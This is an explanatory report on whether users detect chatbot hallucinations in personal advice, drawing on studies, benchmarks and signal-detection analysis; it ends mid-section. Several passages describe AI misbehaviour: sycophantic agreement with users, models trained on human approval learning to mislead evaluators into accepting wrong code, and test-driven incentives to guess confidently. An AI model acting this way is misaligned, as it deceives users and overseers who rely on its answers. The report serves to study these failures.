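# Chatbot hallucination in personal advice: whether users detect it, and whether the model's own admission protects them

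## What a hallucination is, and what people ask chatbots for advice about

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers typed questions in ordinary prose. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text which words tend to follow which, and that uses those patterns to build answers. Sometimes the chatbot hallucinates, which is researchers' term for producing plausible output that is false or unsupported and presenting it as fact.

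More than a billion people now use conversational AI every month, according to *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026). Some of them ask it about their health, money, legal troubles or relationships, and then act on the answer. Can they tell when the chatbot has made something up? Are they any safer if it warns them that it may be wrong, or admits afterwards that it invented the answer?

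### Hallucination and its near relatives

Suppose someone on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The sound answer is that ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people on warfarin, so they should avoid it unless their doctor agrees. The answers below, made up for illustration, are wrong in different ways.

| Kind | Sample answer | What makes it that kind |
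| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary mistake | "Paracetamol is usually the preferred painkiller for people on warfarin." | True, but the user asked about ibuprofen |
| Hallucination | "Yes. Ibuprofen has no effect on bleeding in people on warfarin." | Plausible, false and stated flatly |
| Fabrication | "Yes. A 2019 trial with 1,200 patients found no extra bleeding." | No such trial exists |
| Lie | "There is no known interaction" (from a shop's chatbot, on the owner's instructions) | The owner knows the truth and wants the customer to believe otherwise |
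| Bullshit | "Modern painkillers work in harmony with most treatments." | Whoever wrote the line did not care whether it was true |
| Sycophancy | "Since you've taken both for years without trouble, you can carry on." | The user hinted at the answer they wanted, and got it |

A fabrication is a hallucination that invents something specific, such as a source, a quotation, an event or an ability of the model. A false "yes, that's safe" can be just as dangerous as an invented clinical trial, but the user can try to look up the trial.

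Published definitions of hallucination differ slightly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of model errors (a misspelling is an error but not a hallucination). It also mentions a common alternative, which counts any output that isn't grounded in the training data or the user's prompt. A model that faithfully repeats a false claim from a health website is hallucinating only under the first definition, while a model that guesses and happens to be right is hallucinating only under the second. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) defines hallucination as plausible output that is unfaithful to the relevant source, policy, evidence or decision context. "False or unsupported" is deliberately broad enough to cover all three definitions. It includes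 lucky guesses because only luck protects a user who acts on one.

Some hallucinations contradict the user's prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. A user can catch that error by looking at the word. Other hallucinations, including most bad advice, contradict facts about the outside world, and a user needs prior knowledge or another source to catch them.

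Unlike hallucination, lying and bullshit are defined by the speaker's state of mind. A liar believes a statement is false and wants someone else to accept it. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt reserved that word for speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. Whether a language model has anything like beliefs or indifference is disputed, but the person with the sore knee does not have to settle that. The words "yes, that's safe" would read the same whether they were a hallucination, a lie or bullshit.

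Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe or want, overlaps with the other kinds. A sycophantic answer is true if the user happens to be right, but a false one is usually also a hallucination. One can test for sycophancy by asking the same question twice, once with a hint of the preferred answer and once without, and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Why models guess

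Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Their explanation for why the model gave dates instead of saying "I don't know" has two parts, one for each stage of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a huge collection of text, in practice by predicting the next word over and over. Spelling has patterns, and models rarely misspell. Birthdays have none: knowing a thousand of them is no help with the next. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by way of a simpler task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do the sorting. Call a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and an error otherwise, then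 test this rule on a half-and-half mix of valid statements and random plausible errors. The model's own error rate when it generates text then obeys

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of plausible errors, and δ a measure of miscalibration that is small after pretraining. For each person there are 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so |V|/|E| comes to less than one percent. If the model has no means of telling right dates from wrong ones, it sorts about half of them wrongly, and the formula then puts its rate of false birthdays close to 100%.

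A related result gives a more usable number. The hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least the fraction of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The training text can be free of errors and this still holds. (A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors at all, but it would also have failed to learn the patterns of the text, which was the point of the exercise.)

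Medical facts are less predictable than spelling but more predictable than birthdays. Drugs in the same family behave alike, so a model can learn some patterns, and many leaflets mention warfarin and ibuprofen together. Two medicines that doctors rarely combine might appear together in only one case report. If the theorem is a guide, a pretrained model is most likely to invent an answer about these rare combinations, which are also the ones a patient is most likely to need to ask about.

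The second stage, post-training, is supposed to correct this, but the tests developers use to grade their models reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, while a refusal earns none. Even guessing someone's birthday, with a one-in-365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, and the one that always guesses scores higher than the one that signals its uncertainty. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are, in effect, training them to give confident guesses instead of expressing uncertainty.

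Many developers also train models on people's ratings of answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a model can earn more reward for a plausible fabrication than for admitting it doesn't know.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the tests that developers already care about. Suppose a right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one, and "I don't know" scores zero. If the model has probability *p* of being right, a guess is worth 2*p* − 1 points on average, so guessing beats "I don't know" only when the model is more likely than not to be right. On this account, developers can change how much models guess after post-training, and recent figures support this.

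### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The current version has 3,000 questions with open answers, on subjects that include health, law and business. The firm's net score for the test rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and leaves refusals alone. It also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

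incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This fraction excludes correct answers. It measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one, which is very different from the share of its answers that are false.

In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October it was 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

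The 59% is a share of the questions the model fails to answer correctly, not of all its answers. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. At a rate of 59%, it gives false answers to about 18 of the other 30 and refuses the remaining 12 (counting partial answers as refusals, for simplicity). The user then sees 88 answers, about one in five of them false. With the same accuracy and Argon's 4% rate, a model would give about one false answer and 29 refusals, so the user would see 71 answers, all but one of them correct. Both models in this example know the same amount, but the second is far more willing to refuse when it doesn't know the answer.

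A model can know more than others and still guess. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test in early December, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is in effect the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so Fable 5.2 gave false answers to about 12 questions in every 100, more than half of the 21 it failed to get right. A low rate of false answers doesn't show that a model knows much either, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

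The rate responds to training. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. The firm has since revised the test, removing questions that had become too easy and adding new ones, so figures from before and after October are not strictly comparable. On the newer version, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor.

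These percentages don't give the chance that a particular piece of advice is false. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) filtered the questions in *AA-Omniscience* to be hard for the best models, and the models answered from memory, without search tools. Someone who asks about warfarin and ibuprofen is asking an easier question, and the chatbot may well look up the answer. The difference between models should carry over better to personal advice. When it lacks the knowledge to answer a question, one leading model answers anyway more than half the time, and another almost never does.

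### What people ask for

The best recent evidence on personal questions comes from Cheng and colleagues, who studied real messages instead of asking people what they remembered. They took 60,376 English prompts with some personal or subjective element from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They also used ThoughtTrace, a 2026 collection of 8,526 prompts from 1,058 people. Finally, 52 American volunteers uploaded their own chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026.

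They sorted personal questions by what the user wanted help with, and by whether the user wanted a verdict or material for reaching one. They describe users who ask for a verdict as using the model as an oracle.

| The user wants help with | Asking for a verdict | Asking for help to think | Share asking for a verdict (WildChat, ThoughtTrace) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding themselves or others | Is she upset, going by this text? | What are some ways to read this text? | over 90% in both |
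| Judging right and wrong | Was my manager unfair to me? | What would make such criticism fair or unfair? | over 90% in both |
| Choosing what to do | What should my fitness goals be? | How do people go about setting fitness goals? | 44%, 45% |
| Expressing themselves | Write a text to say I can't come | Make my draft warmer | 56%, 52% |

A language model did the sorting, and it agreed with each of two human annotators a little over 70% of the time, across nine categories where chance would give 11%. The exact shares are therefore approximate, but the gap between over 90% and roughly half is too large for sorting errors to explain. When people want to know what somebody meant, or whether they themselves behaved badly, they nearly always ask the chatbot to tell them.

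Personal questions of these four types made up 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts and 18% of the WildChat ones. The WildChat prompts had already been filtered for personal content, so the share of all WildChat prompts is smaller. Among the volunteers, the most common subjects were relationships and social life, and work and career. These counts leave out factual questions, such as the one about warfarin, so they understate how much advice people seek.

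People seem to be using chatbots far more and, when the subject is personal, asking more readily for a verdict. In the volunteers' histories, the total number of messages doubled each year, and the odds that a personal question asked for a verdict rose by about 40% a year within the same person. Requests for a verdict stayed flat as a share of everything the volunteers typed, partly because they asked for less ghost-writing. The overall share did not change significantly in WildChat either, though that dataset covers barely more than a year.

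People also misjudge how they use chatbots. Before seeing any analysis, the volunteers ranked the ways in which they used AI, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent one. They ranked having the chatbot make a decision third, but it was the most common use in their messages. "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" wrote one. Nearly all of them accepted the analysis as accurate once they saw it. The volunteers already used chatbots for personal matters and were willing to upload years of conversations, so they do not represent the general public. Still, the result is a reason for caution with surveys of chatbot use, which depend on this kind of recall.

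People may also ask an AI for a verdict more often than they would ask a person. Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a real decision with a partner labelled either as an AI or as another participant. The partner was a language model in both cases. People asked for a verdict in 20.0% of their messages when the partner was labelled as an AI, and in 11.1% when it was labelled as human. The label may not explain the whole difference, because the model also had different instructions when it had to pass for human.

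### Which parts of advice a user can check

Advice usually contains more than one kind of statement. Suppose the warfarin patient gets a longer reply: "Ibuprofen raises your risk of bleeding. That risk isn't worth taking for a sore knee. The knee will settle within a week if you rest it. I checked the current prescribing guidance before answering."

The first statement is a fact that a pharmacist or the leaflet in the box can confirm. The second is a judgement. It isn't in any leaflet, but the user can check the facts it rests on, and if it rests on a fabricated trial, it is unsupported. The third is a prediction about the user's life. The user can test it only by waiting to see what happens, and often can't test it at all, because someone who leaves a partner on a chatbot's advice never sees how staying would have gone.

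The last statement is a claim the model makes about itself, and it is the hardest of the four to verify. Some chatbots list the web pages they opened. Without such a list, the user can compare "I checked" only with more output from the same model. A later admission that the model made up the answer is the same kind of claim.

Knowledge tests like AA-Omniscience deal only with facts. Many of the questions that Cheng and colleagues counted call for judgements, which have no agreed right answer. Interpretations fall in between. Whether someone is upset has a true answer, but if the chatbot has only a text message to go on, a confident "yes, she's upset" is unsupported even if it turns out to be right. The user can check the answer by asking her.

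### Noticing, checking and relying

Users may not check an answer even when they could. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research on how people deal with false answers from chatbots, focusing mainly on chatbots offered by companies, hospitals and other organisations. They distinguish three things that studies tend to treat as one. Noticing, which they call skepticism, is recognising that an answer may be wrong or needs checking. Checking, or verification, is comparing the answer with another source. Relying is letting the answer affect a decision.

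Each can happen without the others. The warfarin patient may feel uneasy about the answer but take the ibuprofen anyway, because the knee hurts and the pharmacy is shut. Or they may not take it because they vaguely distrust computers, even though they found no error. Checking can also fail. Someone may look up the drugs, read a page about paracetamol and feel reassured without being any safer. Blanchard and colleagues therefore want researchers to record attempted and successful checks separately.

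The review describes two ways users might notice a hallucination. Something in the answer may look wrong, such as a contradiction or a clash with what the user already knows. Or the user may know that certain types of content, such as citations or medical guidance, deserve suspicion however good they look. The second way would be more useful against a fluent fabrication, but it has less evidence behind it because none of the reviewed studies compared types of content.

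Of the 18 studies in the overview, two examine whether people notice false answers and six examine whether they check answers, while nearly all measure whether they rely on them. Reliance alone doesn't show whether people noticed an error. If fewer people follow a false answer after a change to the chatbot, they may have spotted the error, or they may have become warier of all its answers, including true ones.

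All three steps also assume that the chatbot produces an answer and the user then judges it. The philosopher Lucy Osler argued in 2026 that a user and a chatbot can instead build a false belief together. For example, a user might suspect that their colleagues are plotting against them. The chatbot accepts the suspicion and suggests a motive, the user remembers an incident that fits, and the chatbot adds the incident to the story. A fact-checker might not mark any single reply as false, and the user, who would have to doubt the story, helped write it.

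## Recognising a fabricated answer by reading it

With the pharmacy shut for the night, the warfarin patient has nothing to compare the chatbot's answer with. They can notice that something is wrong only if false answers look different to them from true ones.

Someone who doubts every answer will catch all the false ones, so counting the false answers people catch doesn't measure how well they recognise fabrication. The same problem arose with radar operators in the middle of the last century, because an operator who reports an aircraft at every flicker never misses one. Psychologists dealt with it through signal detection theory, which measures separately how well a person tells two things apart and how readily they report a detection.

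### Sensitivity and response bias

The theory starts from two rates. The hit rate is the share of false answers that a reader doubts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true answers that she doubts. Her sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reader who doubts 84% of false answers and 16% of true ones has a d′ of about 2. One who doubts both kinds equally often has a d′ of 0, however suspicious she is.

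The bell curve comes in because the theory assumes that every answer arouses some amount of suspicion. False answers tend to arouse more of it than true ones, but the two curves overlap, and d′ is the distance between their peaks. The reader doubts any answer that arouses more suspicion than her threshold. Her response bias is the position of that threshold:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

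A positive c means that she leans towards accepting answers, and a negative c that she leans towards doubting them. (The formulas break down for someone who doubts all the false answers or none of the true ones, since z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which uses d′ to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, nudges such rates slightly away from 0 and 1 first.)

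The model from the earlier example answered 88 of 100 questions, 70 correctly and about 18 falsely. Suppose a reader doubts 60% of the false answers and 30% of the true ones.

| | She doubts | She accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 false answers | about 11 | about 7 |
| 70 true answers | 21 | 49 |

Her d′ is 0.25 − (−0.52), or about 0.78, and her c is about 0.14. Only about 34% of the answers she doubts are false, and she still accepts about 7 false answers. Reading carefully helps her somewhat, since about one in eight of the answers she accepts is false, compared with one in five of all 88. But it also leads her to distrust 21 sound answers.

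She could catch more false answers by being warier. But if her ability to tell true answers from false ones (d′) stayed the same, doubting 80% of the false answers would mean doubting about 53% of the true ones too. She would then accept only 4 false answers but reject 37 true ones.

Her doubts also become less reliable as the model improves. The more cautious model in the same example gave 71 answers, about one of them false. The same reader would still doubt 21 of the true ones, so about 97% of her doubts would be mistaken. A reader whose doubts are almost always mistaken will probably stop doubting, and then she will accept the false answer too.

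### How readers do in experiments

In the experiment closest to real advice-seeking, *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, fifteen short chatbot replies about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. Five of the replies were wrong. The share of readers who disagreed that a reply was accurate ranged from 42% to 77% for the wrong replies and from 4% to 30% for the correct ones.

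Pooling the published counts gives a hit rate of 58% and a false-alarm rate of 14%, so d′ is about 1.3 and c about 0.45. Many readers chose "neutral", but counting them as doubters raises d′ only to about 1.4. These readers told true from false noticeably better than the reader in the example, and they leaned towards acceptance.

People who ask about their own symptoms are probably worse at spotting wrong answers than the participants were. The participants read three replies to each complaint in a fixed order and, judging by the numbering, each wrong reply followed a right one about the same symptom. Those who read that chest pain was harmless had just read sound advice about chest pain. A real user gets one answer and isn't asked to rate its accuracy. Denecke and Gabarron also judged the replies' accuracy themselves, without a clinician's review.

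In a 2024 experiment, 419 people from the survey site Prolific rated the accuracy of answers that were genuine or contained either a minor or a major hallucination. They rated the genuine answers highest, then those with minor hallucinations, then those with major ones, and their likes, dislikes and shares followed the same order. So readers get some information about accuracy from the text alone, but small falsehoods pass more easily. In advice, a small falsehood, such as a wrong dose or filing deadline, can do as much harm as a large one.

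In the same experiment, warning people that answers might be inaccurate improved detection without significantly changing how true the genuine answers seemed. The warning seems to have helped people tell fabricated answers from genuine ones, because if it had only made them warier, they would also have rated the genuine answers as less true. Those ratings may still have dropped by too little to reach significance, so wariness may explain part of the improvement. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a different aid, web search results, which readers can check an answer against.

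Readers did much worse when they had to use the answers. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave 196 students a hard 30-question multiple-choice quiz. Some students worked alone, and the others had a simulated chatbot that answered 21 questions correctly and 9 falsely. Each false answer matched one of the wrong options. For example, when asked who designed Hearst Castle in California, the chatbot might name the real architect, Julia Morgan, or an invented one, a struggling Italian immigrant called Giancarlo Fabbroni. After each question, the students saw whether they had got it right.

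Students scored 39% alone, 68% with a neutrally worded chatbot and 69% with a polite one. They did no better by judging the chatbot's answers than they would have by accepting everything it offered, which would have scored 70%.

The acceptance rates support the same conclusion once they are converted into shares of the true and false answers shown. Pak and colleagues report that students with the neutral chatbot accepted a true answer on 64% of trials and a false one on 25%. These figures fit the quiz scores only if they are shares of all 30 questions, 9 of which came with a false answer. If so, the students accepted about 83% of the false answers they saw and 91% of the true ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.4. With the polite chatbot, they accepted about 67% of the false answers and 89% of the true ones, for a d′ of about 0.8. Pak and colleagues' own sensitivity index, which runs from 0.5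 for guessing to 1 for perfection, is 0.79 for the neutral chatbot and 0.80 for the polite one. The index appears to use the unconverted shares, and so to overstate how well the students told true answers from false ones.

Some of these students may have doubted the answer but accepted it anyway. Someone with no idea who designed Hearst Castle does better trusting a source that is right 70% of the time than guessing. The warfarin patient may reason the same way.

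Politeness improved sensitivity, which Pak and colleagues had not expected. Students with the polite chatbot reported more mental effort, so they may have read more attentively. Rewriting the answers to be polite may also have made the false ones odder. The polite version of the Fabbroni story ends with the remark that his credit "warrants polite further inquiry", which a suspicious reader could take as a hint.

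*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that participants who did not know who had written each answer rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, on inflammatory bowel disease, patients could not tell ChatGPT's accuracy from that of medical experts. The better results in the symptom survey may be partly because some of the wrong advice in it was crude.

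### What old errors can show about new models

Most of these false answers came from older models, and many were requested deliberately. Between December 2023 and January 2024, Pak and colleagues instructed Claude and ChatGPT to write wrong but plausible answers. Denecke and Gabarron asked a commercial AI tool for both correct and incorrect replies in 2025. Neither experiment used errors that a current model makes without being asked to.

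Current models make fewer errors on easy questions, so their remaining errors are more likely to concern obscure subjects, which readers know least about. The models also write better. If readers missed a 2023 model's fabrications, there is little reason to expect them to catch a 2026 model's. Evidence that readers caught older fabrications is a weaker guide to how they would do now, because they may have been alerted by clumsy writing that has since disappeared.

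Training can make errors harder to spot without making them rarer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains them on human approval. Evaluators approved of more of the output after training, though it was not necessarily more correct. When they judged computer programs, their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and they accepted more of the wrong programs as right. In signal detection terms, training had moved the bell curves for right and wrong programs closer together, making the two harder to tell apart. Models trained with a better reward misled people far less often, so the problem was rewarding models for convincing the raters.

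### When a reader misses the error

An error that a reader misses might still leave some trace, such as a faint unease that people could learn to act on. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for such a trace in brain activity in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*. Their 27 participants wore caps that recorded the brain's electrical signals. They looked at a picture for six seconds, then read a sentence about it one word at a time and judged whether it matched. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, wrote the sentences, and half of them contained a mistake the model itself had made.

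Participants judged 84% of the 120 sentences correctly, which is not very high given that they had seen the truth a few seconds earlier. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually hasn't seen it.

When participants recognised a false word, their brains responded more strongly to it than to true words. The difference began within about a tenth of a second, in a signal associated with attention, and continued in later signals associated with fitting a word's meaning to its context and reconsidering what one has read. When they missed a false word, their response did not differ significantly from their response to a true word at any stage or in any brain region. A computer program trained on the brain recordings could tell recognised errors from true words very well, but did little better than chance with missed errors.

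The comparison is limited because each participant missed only about seven false words, judging by the recognition rates, and the experiment could detect only medium or large effects. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the brain may register a conflict of meaning without the reader noticing, because one of the signals did not differ significantly between missed and recognised errors. But that signal did not differ significantly between missed errors and true words either, so the evidence from it is largely inconclusive. Still, the data give reason to doubt that a careful reader will feel uneasy about a false answer she otherwise believes.

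### The cues people say they use

When asked how they spot hallucinations, people mostly describe answers that look wrong. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. Of those who had encountered hallucinations, 58% named poor content as the main sign, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students the same question. Just over half of the usable comments described judging the answer directly, and the rest described checking it. Comments in the first group most often mentioned illogical or inconsistent answers, followed by answers that were too long, too general or off topic, answers without sources, and odd behaviour such as agreeing with everything.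 Two students said they could not identify hallucinations at all.

All the people surveyed could describe only the errors they had caught, so the signs they listed may be typical only of errors that are easy to spot. If they missed fabrications that were fluent, consistent and plausible, their answers would leave those out.

Some people who report no hallucinations have probably missed them. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 68% of chatbot users had noticed hallucinations, 18% had not and 14% were unsure. If someone receives 100 factual answers, each with an independent 5% chance of being false, the chance that all 100 are true is below 1%. Some of the 18% may use chatbots only for tasks such as shortening their own text, where invention is rarer. One participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Another began to feel insecure about every answer they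 had ever received after seeing the survey's example of a hallucination.

A cue helps readers tell false answers from true ones (raises d′) only if it appears more often in the false ones. Popular cues vary considerably in how well they meet that test.

**Implausibility** helps readers catch gross errors. In the symptom survey, 77% of readers rejected a reply that told them to ignore their heartburn because heartburn is never dangerous. Only 42% rejected the suggestion that a headache with disturbed vision was probably eye strain or dehydration, and 36% thought it accurate. Most people know it is rash to call a symptom "never dangerous", but eye strain does cause headaches. Hallucinations are plausible by definition, so this cue is weakest where the reader needs it most. It also produces false alarms because some medical facts sound absurd, such as the fact that grapefruit juice can raise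 certain cholesterol drugs to harmful levels in the blood.

**Inconsistency** within an answer shows that some part of it is wrong. But many false answers are consistent, sometimes because the rest of the answer follows from an early error. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) gives an example from engineering. A system took "BVI noise" to mean noise from a "boundary value problem" instead of "blade vortex interaction", and then discussed physics that did not apply. Only a reader who knew what BVI meant could tell that the answer was wrong.

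**Tone** seems nearly useless for spotting a fabricated answer. If 90% of true answers and 90% of false ones sound sure, a reader who doubts every sure-sounding answer has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 90%, and so a d′ of zero. Several students in Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey had noticed that confidence misled them. People may not even register how an answer is worded. Denecke and Gabarron's readers rated how confident each reply sounded on a seven-point scale. The five wrong replies received average ratings between 3.9 and 4.3, though three were worded confidently. The ten right replies received average ratings between 4.8 and 5.8, though five were worded tentatively. Readers seem to have first decided whether they believed a reply, and then thought the ones they believed sounded more confident.

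**Missing sources** are also a poor guide, because much true advice comes without them and fabricated advice may cite several. Nearly a quarter of the students' comments about hallucination problems concerned wrong or non-existent sources. A reader can't tell from a citation alone that the article doesn't exist. Even the specialists in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, who were evaluating answers to scholarly questions, rarely caught invented citation details, and then only by chance, as when one spotted a mistake in their own name.

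It is sensible to be suspicious of a chatbot that agrees with everything, but the person it agrees with is the least likely to find the agreement odd.

### Fluency and prior knowledge

A smooth, specific explanation is some evidence of knowledge when it comes from a person, but not when it comes from a language model. Someone who knows little about medicine tends to hesitate, misuse terms or stay vague. A language model picks up the tone and shape of a medical explanation whether or not it has learned the particular fact, so the sentence about Fabbroni is as well formed as the sentence about Morgan.

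Readers must therefore rely mainly on their own knowledge to tell the two apart. *Can learners navigate imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots* examined how online science and technology learners dealt with a chatbot's factual errors. Li, one of the researchers, told Stevens News that learners who saw no conflict between an answer and what they already knew felt no need to check it. Li pointed out that relying on prior knowledge fails for people who have little of it or hold wrong beliefs. Some participants who were new to a topic assumed that the chatbot knew better. Participants with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors, while those who trusted the chatbot less reported them correctly more often.

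This is a particular problem for advice. An engineer who asks for a summary of her own field can catch a glaring error, but the warfarin patient asked about ibuprofen because they didn't know the answer. The same is true of a tenant who asks how much notice a landlord must give. Patients with a long illness may know their own drugs well enough to catch some mistakes that a newly diagnosed patient would miss. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* reports that ChatGPT once mistook common drug names in questions about bowel disease for the scientific names of mosquitoes, which a patient would be unlikely to believe.

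People may also misjudge how much they know. The quiz experiment randomly assigned students to work with or without a chatbot, and students rated their knowledge of each topic before seeing any chatbot answer. Those with a chatbot rated their knowledge at about 2.7 on average, compared with 1.9 for those without one. Having the chatbot available seems to have made them feel better informed. Feeling well informed about health does not obviously help either. Denecke and Gabarron found no significant link between people's confidence in understanding health information and how much they trusted the replies.

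### Whether people can learn to do better

A warning raised sensitivity in the 2024 experiment, and perhaps politeness did in the quiz. Both may work by getting people to pay more attention, which would fit the early attention signal that Zhu and colleagues found for recognised errors. Lasting skill may be harder to build. The students in the quiz learned after every question whether they had been right, but over 30 questions they still accepted most of the false answers.

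The longest experiment, reported in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), concerns fake news. It followed 67 people over four weeks, with sessions at the start, after two weeks and at the end. In each session, participants judged whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which could search the web and was instructed to argue them out of their mistakes. Finally, they judged new items alone.

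With the chatbot's help, participants' accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher than before the discussion. When they had started out wrong, they changed their minds in 81% of conversations. But they did not learn to tell fake items from real ones themselves. In the last session, their accuracy on new items after the discussion was 15.3 points lower than in the first. Nearly all of the decline came from fake items, which they increasingly took for real, while their accuracy on real items hardly changed. This pattern means they became worse at telling the two apart, as well as more inclined to accept items as real.

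Rani and colleagues take this as a sign that help from AI may weaken people's own ability. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that they learned nothing. At the start of each session, when people were fresh, the decline over four weeks was only 6.8 points and could have been due to chance. Some of the larger drop may therefore reflect tiredness, or a habit of relying on the chatbot that wore off between sessions. The study also had no group that judged the same news without a chatbot. And because the researchers had removed the items that their chatbot got wrong, participants had every reason to trust it and were not being trained to doubt a chatbot.

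The kind of conversation may matter. People tended to do better on fake items at the start of sessions if their chatbot had asked them guiding questions, and worse if it had given the answer away at once. These correlations come from an exploratory analysis, but they fit the common experience of learning little from being told the answer.

Direct teaching looks more promising. The specialists in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* first judged answers without guidance, then with a list of error types. With the list, certain kinds of hallucination were among the errors they identified most often. But they already had the knowledge to spot these errors, and the list only helped them see where to apply it.

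*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a two-hour workshop for school-age students. The students learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. They then discussed faulty answers, predicted whether a prompt would get a good response, and revised it if it didn't. Two days later they solved science problems with a chatbot's help, and managed their use of it better than students who had not attended. In the workshop they had practised, among other things, deciding when an answer needed a follow-up question, which a person can learn without getting better at telling from the text alone which answers are false.

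## Checking the answer, and acting on it unchecked

People who can't recognise a fabrication by reading it can still look the answer up. The warfarin patient can read the leaflet in the box, search the web or ring the pharmacist in the morning. For this to work, the patient has to decide to check, find a source that has the right answer, and be willing to drop a plan that the chatbot has just approved.

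### What a check is worth

Nahar and colleagues measured how much search results help people judge the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. They had 560 American adults read nine questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were genuine, three contained a minor hallucination and three a major one. One group saw no search results. Another saw a screenshot of the top three Google results for each question. A third group got a search box with the question already typed in, ran the search themselves and uploaded a picture of the results. Everyone rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5.

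| What readers had | Genuine answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the answer | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results on the page | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, readers rated genuine answers only 0.32 points higher than minor hallucinations. The gap grew to 0.62 when the page showed search results and to 0.74 when readers searched for themselves. Ratings of genuine answers held steady or rose, so the results helped readers tell true answers from false ones and did not simply make them warier.

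The improvement is limited. Even with search results, minor hallucinations scored about 3.4, on the accurate side of the scale. About nine in ten sets of results contained a correct answer, so many readers had one on their screen and still rated the false answer as more right than wrong. People who enjoy thinking hard were better than others at judging major hallucinations but not minor ones, though they were more confident in all their ratings.

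Readers believed an answer less when the search results on the page contradicted it, but they didn't believe it more when those results confirmed it. Results they had found themselves could either lower or raise their belief. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious of an AI that confirms its own answers.

Companies have a reason to be unenthusiastic about providing search results. Readers who had them rated the chatbot about 0.2 points lower on qualities such as competence and helpfulness, presumably because they had caught more of its mistakes.

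### Who checks, and when

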